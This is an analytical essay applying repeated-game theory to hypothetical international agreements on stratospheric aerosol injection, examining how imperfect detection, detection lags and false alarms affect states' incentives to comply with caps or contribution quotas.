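# Imperfect monitoring in international agreements on climate intervention: how undetected defection changes incentives to comply

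## What the agreement covers and why states might break it

Climate intervention, also called geoengineering, means deliberately altering the planet's environment on a large scale to counteract climate change. The best-studied way to do it quickly is stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI). Aircraft would release reflective particles, or gases that form particles, into the upper atmosphere, creating a thin haze that would cool the Earth by reflecting a little sunlight back to space. No state does this today, and no treaty deals with it directly. If states did agree to forbid, cap or share SAI, there would be no world government to enforce the agreement. Each party would comply only while it expected a breach to do it more harm than good, and that harm would depend heavily on whether the other parties noticed. Game theorists call monitoring imperfect when a breach might go unnoticed.

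### What SAI involves and what it costs

Most proposals would use sulphur dioxide, which turns into droplets of sulphuric acid in the stratosphere, as it does after a large volcanic eruption. The droplets would last one to two years at about 20 kilometres over the tropics or subtropics, where the air is too dry for clouds and rain to remove them, according to *The Technical Feasibility and Costs of SAI* by SRM360, a website about reflecting sunlight. Stratospheric winds would meanwhile carry them around the globe.

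Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, a collection on the geopolitics of climate intervention, estimates that measurable cooling would begin within months of deployment. If the flights stopped, the effect would fade within one to three years (Yahav, Spector and colleagues, 2026, *From Particles to Policy*). A state that wants the cooling therefore has to keep the flights going, for decades if greenhouse gases stay high. Each year it also has to decide again whether to keep its promise about the amount, so a repeated game suits the subject better than a single decision.

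The cost depends on how much cooling a state wants. SRM360 puts the cost of a five-tonne release from a modified business jet, a stunt with no effect on the climate, at around $30 million. Cooling the planet by 0.1°C with releases only in the Arctic would take about 2 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide and billions of dollars a year. Cooling it by 1°C would take 10 to 12 million tonnes and tens of billions of dollars a year.

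Newer aircraft estimates are lower. SRM360's *Planes for SAI May Be Closer and Cheaper Than Previously Thought* describes an unmanned plane design that Iris Aero, a small aerospace company, presented in 2026. A fleet of 267 could lift a million tonnes of material a year. Development would cost about $1.1 billion, the planes $5.34 billion, and flying them about $930 million a year. These estimates come from a company that hopes to build the aircraft, and they exclude airbases, insurance and the material itself. Ten or twelve times the flying cost is still only $9 billion to $11 billion a year. That is near the lower end of the €10 billion to €20 billion a year given in *Does international law prevent SAI deployment?*, a factsheet from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank.

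Any large economy could afford sums like these, so money does not limit the number of possible deployers. Horton, Smith and Keith (2025), in *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?*, examined which states could build the planes and which could withstand the political reaction. For a demanding case, 1°C of cooling by mid-century, they counted ten states with the necessary aerospace industry: the United States, France, Germany, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada, Russia, China, India and Brazil. They argue that only the United States and China could continue against strong opposition, a judgement that assumes both stay far ahead of all other states until at least 2050. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (November 2026) reported a similar conclusion, that rogue players are unlikely to take control of the Earth's temperature.

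A state could breach an agreement with a programme that cools the planet by much less than 1°C, and more states could run one of that size. SRM360 reports from a comparison of three climate models that injection at 13 kilometres near the poles would be close to half as efficient as injection at 21 kilometres in the subtropics. Large passenger jets already reach 13 kilometres, so a state would not need to design a new aircraft. SRM360's article on feasibility estimates that modifying planes and building bases for an Arctic programme would take at least a decade, while CFG thinks a small polar deployment would be feasible within a few years.

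### Free riders and free drivers

Cutting greenhouse gas emissions is expensive for the state that does it, but the benefit spreads over the whole world. Every state would therefore like the others to do the cutting. Economists call a state that leaves the cutting to others a free rider, and free riding makes total cuts smaller than nearly everyone wants.

SAI reverses the problem because the danger is too much cooling. Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, observes that one state could cool the planet cheaply, and that everyone else would have to live with the temperature it chose. A state that wants more cooling than others and can impose it on them is a free driver.

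Weitzman's model is short enough to set out. Each state i has a preferred level of cooling, xᵢ. If the actual level y is above that, each citizen suffers a loss of λ for every unit of excess; if y is below it, the loss is 1 − λ for every unit of shortfall. Weitzman takes λ to be more than one half, on the view that overdoing SAI is riskier than underdoing it. Producing the cooling costs nothing, and other states cannot undo it. With no rules, the outcome is then

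y = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ),

the level that the keenest state prefers. Any state that wants less has no way to get less.

In an invented example, five equally populous states would choose 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.5°C of cooling, and λ is 3/4, the value Weitzman tentatively proposes. Without an agreement, they end up with 1.5°C, and their losses, counting one citizen from each state, total about 3.4. Cooling of 0.2°C minimises the total loss, reducing it to 0.7. The state that wanted 1.5°C bears nearly half of that remaining loss, which will affect its willingness to comply.

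Weitzman calls the model a heroic abstraction, and much of its result depends on the assumptions that others cannot undo the cooling and that a state can act without fear of reprisal. Weitzman says that even a medium-sized economy could deploy SAI "if unopposed", and Horton and colleagues would presumably agree, since their shorter list concerns states that meet opposition. The maximum in Weitzman's formula is therefore best read as the outcome when nothing restrains the state that wants the most cooling. Furini and Finus (2026), in *Challenges and Opportunities of Solar Geoengineering for Climate Governance*, review the theoretical work on when this free-driver problem might be avoided or softened.

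### The law as it stands in late 2026

Existing law would not hold it back by much. CFG went through the relevant treaties and found no effective barrier to a state that decides to deploy SAI alone:

- The Environmental Modification Convention bans only hostile uses, and only 78 states have joined it.
- Parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity have adopted decisions that urge restraint, but the decisions do not bind, and the United States is not a party.
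- The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer has universal membership and a procedure for adding substances. Sulphur dioxide is not on its list.
- The Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution deals with pollution near the ground and has 51 parties, China not among them.
- The Chicago Convention on civil aviation does not apply to state aircraft, the kind most likely to fly the missions.

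A state can bar foreign state aircraft from its own airspace, but that airspace ends 12 nautical miles from the coast, and the particles drift everywhere anyway. States also have a general duty to prevent significant harm to other states. CFG describes this duty as mainly procedural, in that a deploying state should assess the impacts, consult those affected and take precautions. A state claiming injury would have to prove both the harm and its source, which CFG considers extremely hard without an international monitoring system.

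States have been slow to adopt new rules. Lazard counts two resolutions on sunlight reflection proposed at the UN Environment Assembly, neither of which passed. *Solar Geoengineering* (2026), by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, found no international consensus on how to regulate SAI, although at least two start-ups have raised private money for it and one has been sending sulphur dioxide up by balloon since 2022. Any breach discussed here would therefore be of an agreement that states have not yet written.

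### Two kinds of promise

Such an agreement can require restraint, provision, or both. In a restraint agreement, which addresses free driving, the parties promise not to deploy, or to deploy no more than an agreed amount. In a provision agreement, they promise to contribute something costly, such as emission cuts or a share of a joint SAI programme, and the concern is free riding. If each member of a joint programme has a quota, a member can break its promise of restraint by exceeding the quota or its promise of provision by falling short.

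A coalition member allotted a million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year could secretly breach the agreement by releasing 1.2 million tonnes from its usual bases and reporting one million. SRM360 cites a rule of thumb of 0.1°C of cooling per million tonnes a year for high-altitude injection, so the excess would give the member about 0.02°C of extra cooling. Yahav and colleagues warn of this kind of breach. They write that any participant could quietly change its injection rate, and that mixing in the stratosphere would obscure the origin of the particles within weeks. Three of the four have a commercial interest in the problem because they work for Stardust, a company that develops traceable particles as an alternative to sulphates, but the mixing is ordinary atmospheric physics and can be established without relying on them.

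The same member could also cheat on provision. Suppose it has promised to lift a million tonnes but would rather save the money. It flies every scheduled mission with its tanks four-fifths full and logs them as full. The bases look busy, but the aerosol layer ends up slightly thinner than planned. How well instruments could detect either kind of cheating depends on aerosol physics and inspection.

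In both breaches, the cheating state benefits immediately, and the other parties are harmed whether or not they know the cause.

### The game, played once and played repeatedly

The standard model of this structure is a public-goods game. In a version with two states, A and B, each decides whether to contribute. A state that contributes gives up 7, and its contribution provides a benefit of 5 to each state, including itself. Each contribution therefore leaves the pair better off by 3 but the contributor worse off by 2. The table shows the payoffs in arbitrary units, with A's first.

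| | B complies | B breaches |
|---|---|---|
| A complies | 3, 3 | −2, 5 |
| A breaches | 5, −2 | 0, 0 |

The same table applies to a restraint agreement between two states that would each like some extra cooling. A state that holds back forgoes cooling worth 2 to itself and spares the other state 5 in harm. If both hold back, each is better off by 3 than if neither did.

If the game is played only once, both states breach. If B complies, A gets 5 by breaching and 3 by complying. If B breaches, A gets 0 by breaching and −2 by complying. A therefore gets 2 more by breaching whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so each ends up with 0 instead of the 3 it would get if both complied.

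The later analysis relies mainly on two quantities from the table. The breach gain, b = 5 − 3 = 2, is what a state gains in one period by breaching while the others comply. The punishment loss, L = 3 − 0 = 3, is how much worse off it is in each period after cooperation ends than it would be if cooperation continued.

L matters when the game is repeated, because a state that expects to play again in later years has something to lose by cheating today. How much that future loss matters now depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of the next period's payoff relative to this period's. With δ = 0.9, a payoff of 10 next year is worth 9 now, and the same payoff a year later is worth 8.1.

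The states also need a rule for responding to a breach. The simplest is the trigger strategy, where each state complies until someone breaches, then stops complying for good. Harstad's (2024) survey of the theory of climate agreements, *On International Cooperation*, uses a punishment of this type, in which everyone returns to business as usual as soon as they observe a single defection. Harstad also explains why compliance can be harder to secure than membership. If a state stays out at the outset, the others can adjust, but a member that cheats can expect the rest to keep their promises until they observe the breach.

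The benchmark case gives monitoring every advantage. Everyone sees a breach by the end of the period in which it happens, nobody mistakes compliance for a breach, and the response begins in the next period. A state that complies for ever receives

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

A state that breaches now receives 5 in this period and 0 from then on. Complying is at least as good when 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5, that is, when δ ≥ 0.4.

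In general terms, a breach brings in b once and costs L in every later period. The present value of that stream of losses is δL/(1 − δ). Compliance pays if

b ≤ δL/(1 − δ), which rearranges to δ ≥ b/(b + L).

With b = 2 and L = 3, the threshold is again 2/5, or 0.4, because only the ratio of b to L matters. Tripling the temptation b to 6 raises the threshold to about 0.67, and so does cutting the punishment loss L to 1.

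The threat is credible within the model because once both states have stopped complying, neither can do better by resuming alone (it would get −2 instead of 0). A high δ makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because two states that both breach from the first day are also in equilibrium, however patient they are.

A threshold of 0.4 is easy to meet. A government that discounts the future at 5% a year has a δ of about 0.95 when a period lasts one year. The cooperation it would lose by breaching is then worth 0.95 × 3/0.05 = 57, compared with a gain of 2 from the breach. Even a government that sees a 50% chance of losing office within the year, and cares nothing for its successor, has a δ of about 0.48 and still complies. With payoffs like these, hidden breaches can seriously threaten an agreement only if monitoring is inadequate or the punishment is weaker than assumed.

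Harstad notes that when δ is below the threshold, states can often still sustain a less ambitious agreement, with emissions above the ideal level but below business as usual. This works when a smaller promise reduces the temptation to cheat proportionally more than the value of the deal. It would not help in the game above, because halving every contribution halves both b and L and leaves the threshold at 0.4.

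Harstad models emissions and green technology, while Weitzman models a single choice of cooling level. No published model appears to place covert aerosol injection in a repeated game with imperfect monitoring, so applying the threshold to SAI means combining two literatures. They fit together fairly well for provision agreements, but less well for restraint agreements because of the free driver.

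If the five states agree to cap cooling at 0.2°C, the state that wanted 1.5°C loses 0.325 in every period it complies (a shortfall of 1.3 times a weight of 1/4). If it breaches and the agreement collapses, it gets its 1.5°C and loses nothing. This state gains from the end of cooperation, so its L is negative on aerosols alone, and no discount factor, however close to 1, makes compliance worthwhile. To make it comply, the other states need a sanction unrelated to aerosols, perhaps stopping payments or restricting trade. Setting L = 3 for a restraint agreement therefore assumes that they have a sanction of that size and would use it.

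## How the chance and delay of detection change the gain from a breach

In the benchmark game, every breach was detected in the period it happened. Suppose instead that a breach raises an alarm in that period with detection probability p. Otherwise, nobody notices and the parties carry on as before. To keep the algebra short, assume that there are no false alarms and that an alarm ends cooperation permanently.

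### A chance of going unnoticed

Take a state that is thinking of breaching for one period and then going back to compliance. It gains b straight away. With probability p an alarm follows and brings the same later losses as in the benchmark, worth δL/(1 − δ). The expected loss is p times that amount, so compliance pays if

b ≤ δpL/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives b − δb ≤ δpL. Adding δb to both sides gives b ≤ δ(b + pL), and therefore

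δ ≥ b/(b + pL).

This is the benchmark threshold with pL in place of L. A 10% chance of losing 3 a year deters a breach just as much as a certain loss of 0.3 a year. The table keeps b = 2 and L = 3. Its last column expresses the threshold as the highest discount rate per period at which the state still complies, which is pL/b.

| Detection probability p | Average periods before an alarm, if the breach continues | Lowest δ for compliance | Highest discount rate |
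|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 150% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.57 | 75% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.87 | 15% |
| 0.02 | 50 | 0.97 | 3% |

A patient government complies even when the chance of detection is low. At δ = 0.9, it complies if p is at least about 0.074, and a government that discounts at 5% a year complies if the annual chance of an alarm is one in thirty. The government with a 50% chance of losing office within the year complied when every breach was detected, but now complies only if p is more than 0.7.

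A state that gets away with a breach can of course do it again. Let G be the expected gain from breaching in every period until an alarm sounds. The first period brings the same gain and the same risk as before, and with probability 1 − p the state then faces the same prospect one period later:

G = b − δpL/(1 − δ) + δ(1 − p)G.

Solving for G gives

G = [b − δpL/(1 − δ)] / [1 − δ(1 − p)].

The denominator is always positive, so G is positive exactly when a one-period breach yields a gain. The compliance condition therefore stays the same, but the size of the gain changes. At δ = 0.9 and p = 0.02, breaching for one year is worth 1.5 and breaching until an alarm is worth 12.4.

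*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026), a paper on coordination failures in labour markets and AI governance, proves the condition for any number of players. It also shows that where this arrangement fails, no other arrangement based on public signals can sustain permanent full cooperation, provided the other players cannot push a cheat's payoff below what it would get if nobody cooperated. An outside sanction, such as a trade restriction, could push that payoff lower and would enter the formula as a larger L.

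Poor monitoring, like impatience, may make an agreement shallower without destroying it. In Harstad's climate game, smaller promises are easier to keep because the cost of a contribution rises with its square, while the benefit to others rises only in proportion. Harstad then adds a probability p that the others observe and punish a breach. If punishment is permanent, states can sustain contributions up to a fraction 2δp/(1 − δ + δp) of the ideal. At δ = 0.9, they can sustain the ideal if p is at least 0.11, but only 62% of it at p = 0.05 and 31% at p = 0.02. Harstad also considers punishments that end after a fixed time, which deter less. In the two-state game at δ = 0.9, replacing permanent punishment with a five-year one raises the lowest p that deters a breach from 0.074 to 0.18.

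*Exploring the stability of solar geoengineering agreements* (Lehmann 2022) contains the closest published model for SAI itself. In the model, one bloc wants a cooler planet and the other a warmer one, and each can push the temperature its own way. Both also dislike the intervention itself, with a weight z for how risky they believe it to be. If cooperation ends, one bloc cools while the other warms, and most of the effort cancels out. Even the bloc that wants more cooling therefore loses something if cooperation ends, unlike the free driver in Weitzman's model, whom nobody can counteract.

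When both blocs observe every breach, Lehmann's threshold for δ rises with perceived risk, from 0.20 at z = 1 to 0.29 at z = 4 and 0.31 at z = 10. Blocs that perceive more risk would intervene less after a breakdown, so the breakdown is a weaker punishment. Lehmann's model builds on *Contesting the Climate* (Bas and Mahajan, 2020), which also covers military force. Of the extensions Bas and Mahajan outline, Lehmann considers imperfect monitoring particularly important because a chance of going unnoticed would change the incentives "radically", but leaves it to further research.

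The compliance condition gives a rough idea of how much the chance of detection, p, matters. A threshold of 0.20 means that L is four times b. The threshold rises to 0.71 if p falls to 0.1, and to 0.93 if p falls to 0.02. For z = 10, the corresponding thresholds are 0.82 and 0.96.

### Certain but late detection

Monitoring can also be reliable but slow, for instance if inspectors report only every few years. Let k be the detection lag, the number of periods a breach goes on before the others notice it. The breaching state gains b in each of those periods, worth b(1 − δᵏ)/(1 − δ) in total, and loses L in every period afterwards, worth δᵏL/(1 − δ). Compliance pays if b(1 − δᵏ) ≤ δᵏL, or

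δᵏ ≥ b/(b + L).

With b = 2 and L = 3, the threshold for δ is 0.40 when k = 1, 0.83 when k = 5 and 0.96 when k = 25. Harstad's lecture notes, *Environmental Problems as Repeated Games*, treat the lag equivalently by setting the length of a period to the time others take to observe emissions. A δ of 0.95 per year becomes 0.77 over a five-year period, well above the 0.4 needed, but 0.28 over a twenty-five-year period, which is too low.

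With a fixed lag, short and long breaches no longer give the same condition for compliance. Suppose δ = 0.8 and k = 5. Breaching for one year gains the state 2 but brings later losses worth 4.9, so it is worse off overall. But the others will learn of that first breach after five years whatever the state does next, so it can breach in the remaining four years without adding to those losses. Breaching in all five years gains it 6.7, which is more than the 4.9 it loses. A state in this position would therefore breach for the full five years rather than briefly.

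For a given average delay, unpredictable detection deters a breach better than a fixed lag. At δ = 0.9, the state complies under a fixed lag of up to eight years. With a constant chance of detection each year, it complies even when the average wait is thirteen and a half years, because detection may come early, when the state discounts its losses least.

### Breaches of different sizes

So far the state has had only one possible breach, and its size has not affected the chance of detection. In Lehmann's model, if one bloc wants 2 degrees of cooling and the other wants 1 degree of warming, with z = 1, each bloc deploys one-sixth of a unit of cooling under the most stable agreement. If the bloc that wants cooling cheated, its best choice would be to deploy eleven-twelfths of a unit, five and a half times its share. A breach that large would be much harder to hide than an excess of a few per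 cent.

Let x be the size of the breach, b(x) the gain from it and p(x) the chance that it raises an alarm. A breach of size x pays if

b(x)/p(x) > δL/(1 − δ).

The right-hand side is 27 when δ = 0.9 and L = 3. The table uses b(x) = 2x, so a full breach of size 1 is again worth 2, and covers four invented detection curves.

| Chance of an alarm, p(x) | Sizes that pay | Size the state would choose |
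|---|---|---|
| x² | Below 0.074 | 0.037 |
| 0.05x | All | 1 |
| 0.1x | None | No breach |
| 0.05 at any size | Above 0.675 | 1 |

A state keeps a hidden breach small when the chance of an alarm rises faster than the gain as the breach grows, for example with the square of the breach's size. If the chance and the gain rise in proportion, the state either breaches in full or complies. A risk that is the same for a breach of any size, perhaps the risk that an insider talks, deters small breaches but leaves large ones attractive.

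The chance of detecting a covert SAI programme that starts from nothing probably rises steeply with the programme's size. Smith, Alberola and colleagues (2026), in *On the detectability by uninvolved parties of covert stratospheric aerosol injection programs*, conclude that a state could easily hide small experiments with negligible effects at the surface. They argue that if a programme were large enough to change another state's climate, its sulphur plumes and aircraft would reveal it long before the climate changed. An earlier study by Smith and Gernot Wagner, described in Physics World's *Could an anti-global warming atmospheric spraying program really work?*, sets out a programme that would fly just over 4,000 missions with eight aircraft in its first year and more than 60,000 missions a year by its fifteenth. Smith told the magazine that nobody could expect a global programme on that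 scale to stay secret.

These arguments are weaker when a member of a joint programme quietly raises its injection rate, the case that worried Yahav and colleagues. Observers already expect to see the member's planes and plumes, so the chance of an alarm could stay close to zero up to a larger x than it would for a newcomer.

Taxpayers behave much as this reasoning predicts. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) took a sample of over 40,000 people in Denmark, thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the rest. The following year they sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups. Evasion was close to zero on income that third parties such as employers also reported to the tax authority, and substantial on income that only the taxpayer reported. The letters changed what people declared about self-reported income but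 had no effect on what they declared about third-party-reported income. Although states differ from taxpayers, a state with several ways to breach an agreement has the same reason to pick the one that others observe least.

Small breaches can still add up. If ten members of a joint programme each released an extra 0.2 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year, the rule of thumb of 0.1°C per million tonnes implies about 0.2°C of extra cooling, as much as the five states in the earlier example agreed to in total. Repeating a breach year after year adds less, because the droplets last only a year or two. Secret shortfalls in emission cuts are worse in this respect, because carbon dioxide accumulates.

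Repetition does leave evidence, though. *Test-then-Punish* (2026) examines how players in a repeated game could base punishment on a statistical test, much as anti-doping authorities do, and respond once enough evidence has built up. Suppose the yearly measurements of a state's releases contain independent random errors, and the state exceeds its quota by half the standard deviation of those errors. No single year looks suspicious, but the average over sixteen years would lie two standard errors above the quota. An excess half as large would take sixty-four years to stand out as clearly. (A test like this will sometimes accuse a state that complied, and false alarms have costs of their own.)

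A small, steady breach therefore works like a breach with a long detection lag, and halving its size quadruples the lag. If the larger excess is worth 2 a year and L is 3, the lag condition requires a δ of 0.94 to deter it. The smaller excess is worth only 1 a year but requires a δ of 0.98. Statistical testing reduces the scope for small breaches but does not eliminate it.

### Purposes that secrecy defeats

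For several plausible motives, the gain b depends on whether anybody knows about the breach, although it has so far been treated as the same in either case. Finus and Furini (2022) identify conditions under which the threat to deploy geoengineering can stabilise a large climate agreement. A threat works only if the other states know about it, so a secret fleet is no use for bargaining. A government that wants credit from voters for cooler summers has to tell them what it did. Lange et al. (2025), in *Detectability of possible geoengineering experiments*, observe that companies may see a chance to earn money from SAI and name the start-up Make Sunsets as an example. A company that sells cooling to the public has to advertise it.

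If half of the usual gain of 2 depends on publicity, a secret breach is worth only 1, and at δ = 0.9 a detection probability of 0.037 deters it. The state could breach openly and collect the full 2, but detection would then be certain (p = 1), so better monitoring would make no difference and deterrence would depend only on the size of the punishment.

Other gains are available even if the breach stays secret. The member that flies with its tanks four-fifths full saves the same money either way. Extra cooling also occurs either way, but an amount small enough to hide, such as 0.02°C, would be hard for even the state's own farmers to notice. Hidden breaches therefore look more tempting in provision agreements than in restraint agreements.

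That judgement assumes that states breach to influence the temperature or to save money. *It's Not the Climate, Stupid* criticises game models and scenario exercises for assuming that deployment would follow a "climate logic", when national security or commercial advantage might drive it instead. For example, a military that wanted to practise high-altitude injection might value a release too small to cool the climate, but a model based on preferred temperatures would estimate almost no gain from it.

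### How well the assumptions hold

Treating p as constant is mainly a convenience. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement between two rival powers to pause the development of advanced AI, in which detection helps only if it comes while the other side can still respond. If monitoring uncovers a secret programme at a rate of m per month and the response window is w months, the chance of detection in time is 1 − e^(−mw). This chance can deter a breach without being close to 1, but it falls as the window shrinks. In Gan's example, computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a cheat needs less and less time to catch up. The window shrinks from 12 months at the start to 5.74 after two years. Cooperation requires a window of at least 6.89 months, so it lasts only until month 18.9.

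SAI has no obvious counterpart to that closing window, because the cooling fades within one to three years of the last flight and a late response still hurts the violator. The chance of detection could still rise as instruments improve, or fall as violators learn where they are weak.

The compliance condition also compares averages, so it treats a certain loss of 1 and a 10% risk of losing 10 as equal. At δ = 0.9 and p = 0.02, a one-year breach offers a certain gain of 2 and a 2% risk of losses worth 27, or an average loss of 0.54. A government would have to weigh losses 3.7 times as heavily as gains before it complied, which a cautious government might do. A government facing a ruinous drought might instead accept a gamble that is bad on average. In both cases the decision depends on the government's own estimate of p, which may be far from the true value.

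Harstad and Lehmann treat each country as a single decision-maker, but a covert programme needs pilots, engineers and suppliers, any of whom might talk. If each has an independent 0.1% chance of talking in a given year, 77 people are enough to bring p to 0.074. But divisions within a state can weaken deterrence. A minister who orders a breach may be out of office before the punishment begins, and an agency acting without its government's knowledge may give little thought to what the state as a whole would lose.

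The condition with a constant p assumes that a breach not detected in the period when it occurs is never detected. Suppose instead that p is 0.02 and that each year there is also a 10% chance that evidence of earlier cheating surfaces, perhaps from a defector or an archive. From its second year, a continuing breach then has a nearly 12% chance of being detected each year, which at δ = 0.9 is enough to deter a state that has never cheated. But a state that has already cheated would still face the 10% risk if it stopped. Another year of cheating gains it 2 and raises the risk by less than two percentage points, for an expected loss of about 0.26. A new government that inherited a secret programme would therefore have reason to continue it, even if it would never have started one.

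## False alarms and the cost of punishing on uncertain evidence

In the model so far, alarms occur only when a state has cheated. Real monitoring also produces alarms when all the states have complied, for example because a volcanic eruption or a large wildfire has put particles into the stratosphere. The false-alarm probability q is the chance of such an alarm in a given period. If the evidence never gives certainty, states that respond only when they are certain of a breach will never respond, and each could cheat and collect b at no risk. Deterrence then requires states to act on uncertain evidence, which means they will sometimes impose penalties when everyone has complied.

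### Price wars in a cartel where nobody cheats

Economists first worked through this problem for cartels. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) considers firms that agree to hold back output to keep the price high. Each firm can see the market price but not how much the others produce, and the price falls if a firm secretly overproduces or if demand is weak.

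The firms agree on a trigger price. As long as the market price stays above it, each firm produces its agreed share. If the price drops below it, a price war begins, in which all the firms expand to the output they would choose without a cartel. After a fixed number of periods, they return to their agreed shares. A firm that overproduces earns more today but makes a price war more likely. In equilibrium these two effects balance at the agreed output, so no firm overproduces. Weak demand still sometimes pushes the price below the trigger, which starts a price war even though every firm has complied.

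The firms can work out that nobody cheated, yet they still go through with the price war. Green and Porter explain that a firm holding back alone while the others expanded would lose money, and that if firms ignored low prices, they could overproduce without risk and restraint would collapse. This explains why no single firm cuts back during a price war, but all the firms together would gain by ending it, and the model does not consider whether they might agree to do so. Governments that had just suffered a false alarm would have the same reason to forgive each other, and if they expected forgiveness, the threat of punishment would deter less.

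In this model, price wars hold a cartel together, although they used to be seen as evidence that it was failing. Green and Porter give the example of an industry where each normal week has a 2.5% chance of starting a ten-week price war, or about one price war a year. They report that these figures are close to Porter's estimates for American rail freight in the 1880s. Such an industry would spend about a fifth of its time in price wars.

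The comparison with SAI is close in some ways. The total thickness of the aerosol layer resembles the market price, since it depends on what everyone releases and on chance. Green and Porter also assume that firms cannot single out a suspect for punishment, which is realistic if states can measure only the total. But their assumption of a stable environment fits badly, because continued warming would change how much cooling each state wants.

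### Splitting a payoff into today and later

Green and Porter chose the form of the punishment in advance. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1990), in *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, developed a method for finding the best equilibrium without fixing that form first. Levin (2006), in *Repeated Games II*, explains the method by comparing it to an employer motivating a worker with promised rewards and penalties. In a repeated game, the rewards and penalties are future payoffs. Nobody outside the game enforces them, so each promised future must itself be an equilibrium that the players would carry out.

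A set of payoffs is self-generating if the players can support every payoff in it by promising only future payoffs from the same set. Every payoff in such a set is an equilibrium payoff, so one can check an arrangement without following it through an infinite future.

The two-state game with b = 2 and L = 3 gives a short example. Let δ = 0.9, p = 0.6 and q = 0.1, and count payoffs as discounted totals from the current period onwards. The set {0, 26} is self-generating if the states can hold a public lottery:

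- **A payoff of 0.** Both states breach for ever. Neither gains by complying alone.
- **A payoff of 26.** Both states comply. After an alarm, a lottery ends cooperation permanently with a probability of 0.171, so an alarm costs each state 0.171 × 26 = 4.44 on average.

With the second arrangement, a state that complies now expects

3 + 0.9 × (26 − 0.1 × 4.44) = 26,

and a state that breaches now expects

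5 + 0.9 × (26 − 0.6 × 4.44) = 26.

A state gains nothing by breaching, so compliance is an equilibrium. With perfect monitoring, each state would get 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. Punishments that follow false alarms reduce this by 4, to 26.

A better scheme could not recover all of that 4. Levin's argument assumes that every signal has some chance of appearing whatever the players do. To get the full 30, both states would have to receive 3 in every period, including the periods after an alarm. But then their future would be the same with or without an alarm, so each would breach today.

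### What false alarms cost a climate agreement

*Compliance Technology and Self-Enforcing Agreements* (Harstad, Lancia and Russo, 2019) applies this method to climate treaties, and Harstad's lecture notes set out the same model. Countries cannot see each other's emissions and can measure the global total only with error, so they can miss breaches and raise false alarms.

Let D be the loss to each state when an alarm sounds, valued at the start of the next period. A breach brings in b and raises the chance of that loss from q to p, so compliance pays if

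b ≤ δ(p − q)D.

The smallest penalty that works is D = b/[δ(p − q)]. States that always comply still suffer it with probability q, so false alarms cost each of them, in every period of cooperation,

δqD = qb/(p − q).

This loss does not depend on the discount factor. A more patient state needs a slightly smaller penalty to deter it, but it also gives more weight to mistaken penalties, and the two effects cancel. As long as an alarm in any single period leads to a penalty for everyone, only better evidence or a smaller temptation to defect can remove the loss.

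Patience still matters for whether the states can make the penalty large enough. The worst they can do is to end cooperation permanently, which costs each of them [L − qb/(p − q)]/(1 − δ). Requiring D to be no larger than this gives

δ ≥ b/[(1 − q)b + (p − q)L].

When q = 0, this is the threshold from the previous section, b/(b + pL). Since δ is below 1, the condition can hold only if (p − q)L exceeds qb. The table uses b = 2, L = 3 and q = 0.1. Its last two columns assume that δ = 0.9 and that the states suspend cooperation for a whole number of years after an alarm.

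| Detection probability p | Loss per period | Lowest δ for compliance | Length of each suspension | Share of years in suspension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.61 | 2 years | 17% |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.83 | 8 years | 44% |
| 0.12 | More than L | None | None long enough | – |

In the second row, two states that never cheat would spend nearly half their time without cooperation. In the third, an alarm is almost as likely after compliance as after a breach, and the agreement fails however patient the states are. Without false alarms, the same detection probability of 0.12 would deter any state with a δ of at least 0.85.

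The best suspension length in Harstad's model is the shortest one that deters a breach, because a longer suspension gives up cooperation unnecessarily. This length falls as states become more patient. With p = 0.3, it is 14 years at a discount factor of δ = 0.85 and 6 years at δ = 0.95.

In the model, each year of suspension does equal harm, which may be wrong for a joint SAI programme. The cooling would fade only gradually, so the second year of a suspension could do far more damage than the first. A shorter suspension might then be enough to deter breaches, but a long one triggered by a false alarm would also do more harm.

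In this equilibrium every alarm is false, because nobody ever cheats. A government that imposed a penalty would be punishing conduct it had no reason to believe had occurred. Actual governments are less predictable, but even if a state cheated in one year out of twenty, about three alarms in four would still be false with p = 0.6 and q = 0.1. Ministers might find it hard to defend sanctions on that evidence.

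### Where to set the alarm

States usually have some choice over p and q, because they must decide how high a reading has to be before they treat it as an alarm. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed breaches.

Harstad models this by adding a normally distributed random shock to global emissions. Suppose similarly that yearly readings of the aerosol layer have normally distributed errors and that a breach raises the expected reading by one standard deviation. The next table again uses b = 2, L = 3 and δ = 0.9 and gives the threshold in standard deviations above the reading expected when everyone complies.

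| Threshold | False-alarm probability q | Detection probability p | Loss per period | Suspension needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.159 | 0.500 | 0.93 | 3.6 years |
| 2 | 0.023 | 0.159 | 0.33 | 9.0 years |
| 2.34 | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.24 | Permanent |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.023 | – | None long enough |

Raising the threshold from 1 to 2.34 makes detection much less likely but leaves the states better off. The ratio of p to q rises from about 3 to more than 9, so an extreme reading is much better evidence of a breach than a moderately high one. Harstad proves more generally that the best arrangement in this model combines the harshest punishment, a permanent end to cooperation, with the highest threshold at which that punishment still deters a breach.

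Pearce (1992), quoted in the blog post *green porter model and aps1986* (2010), gives the same reason in the case of cartels. If the players punish less severely, they must punish after a wider range of outcomes, which distinguishes less well between good and bad behaviour. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1990) call the related mathematical property "bang-bang" in their abstract, meaning that the promised futures can all come from the extremes, with players either continuing with the best equilibrium or switching to the worst one.

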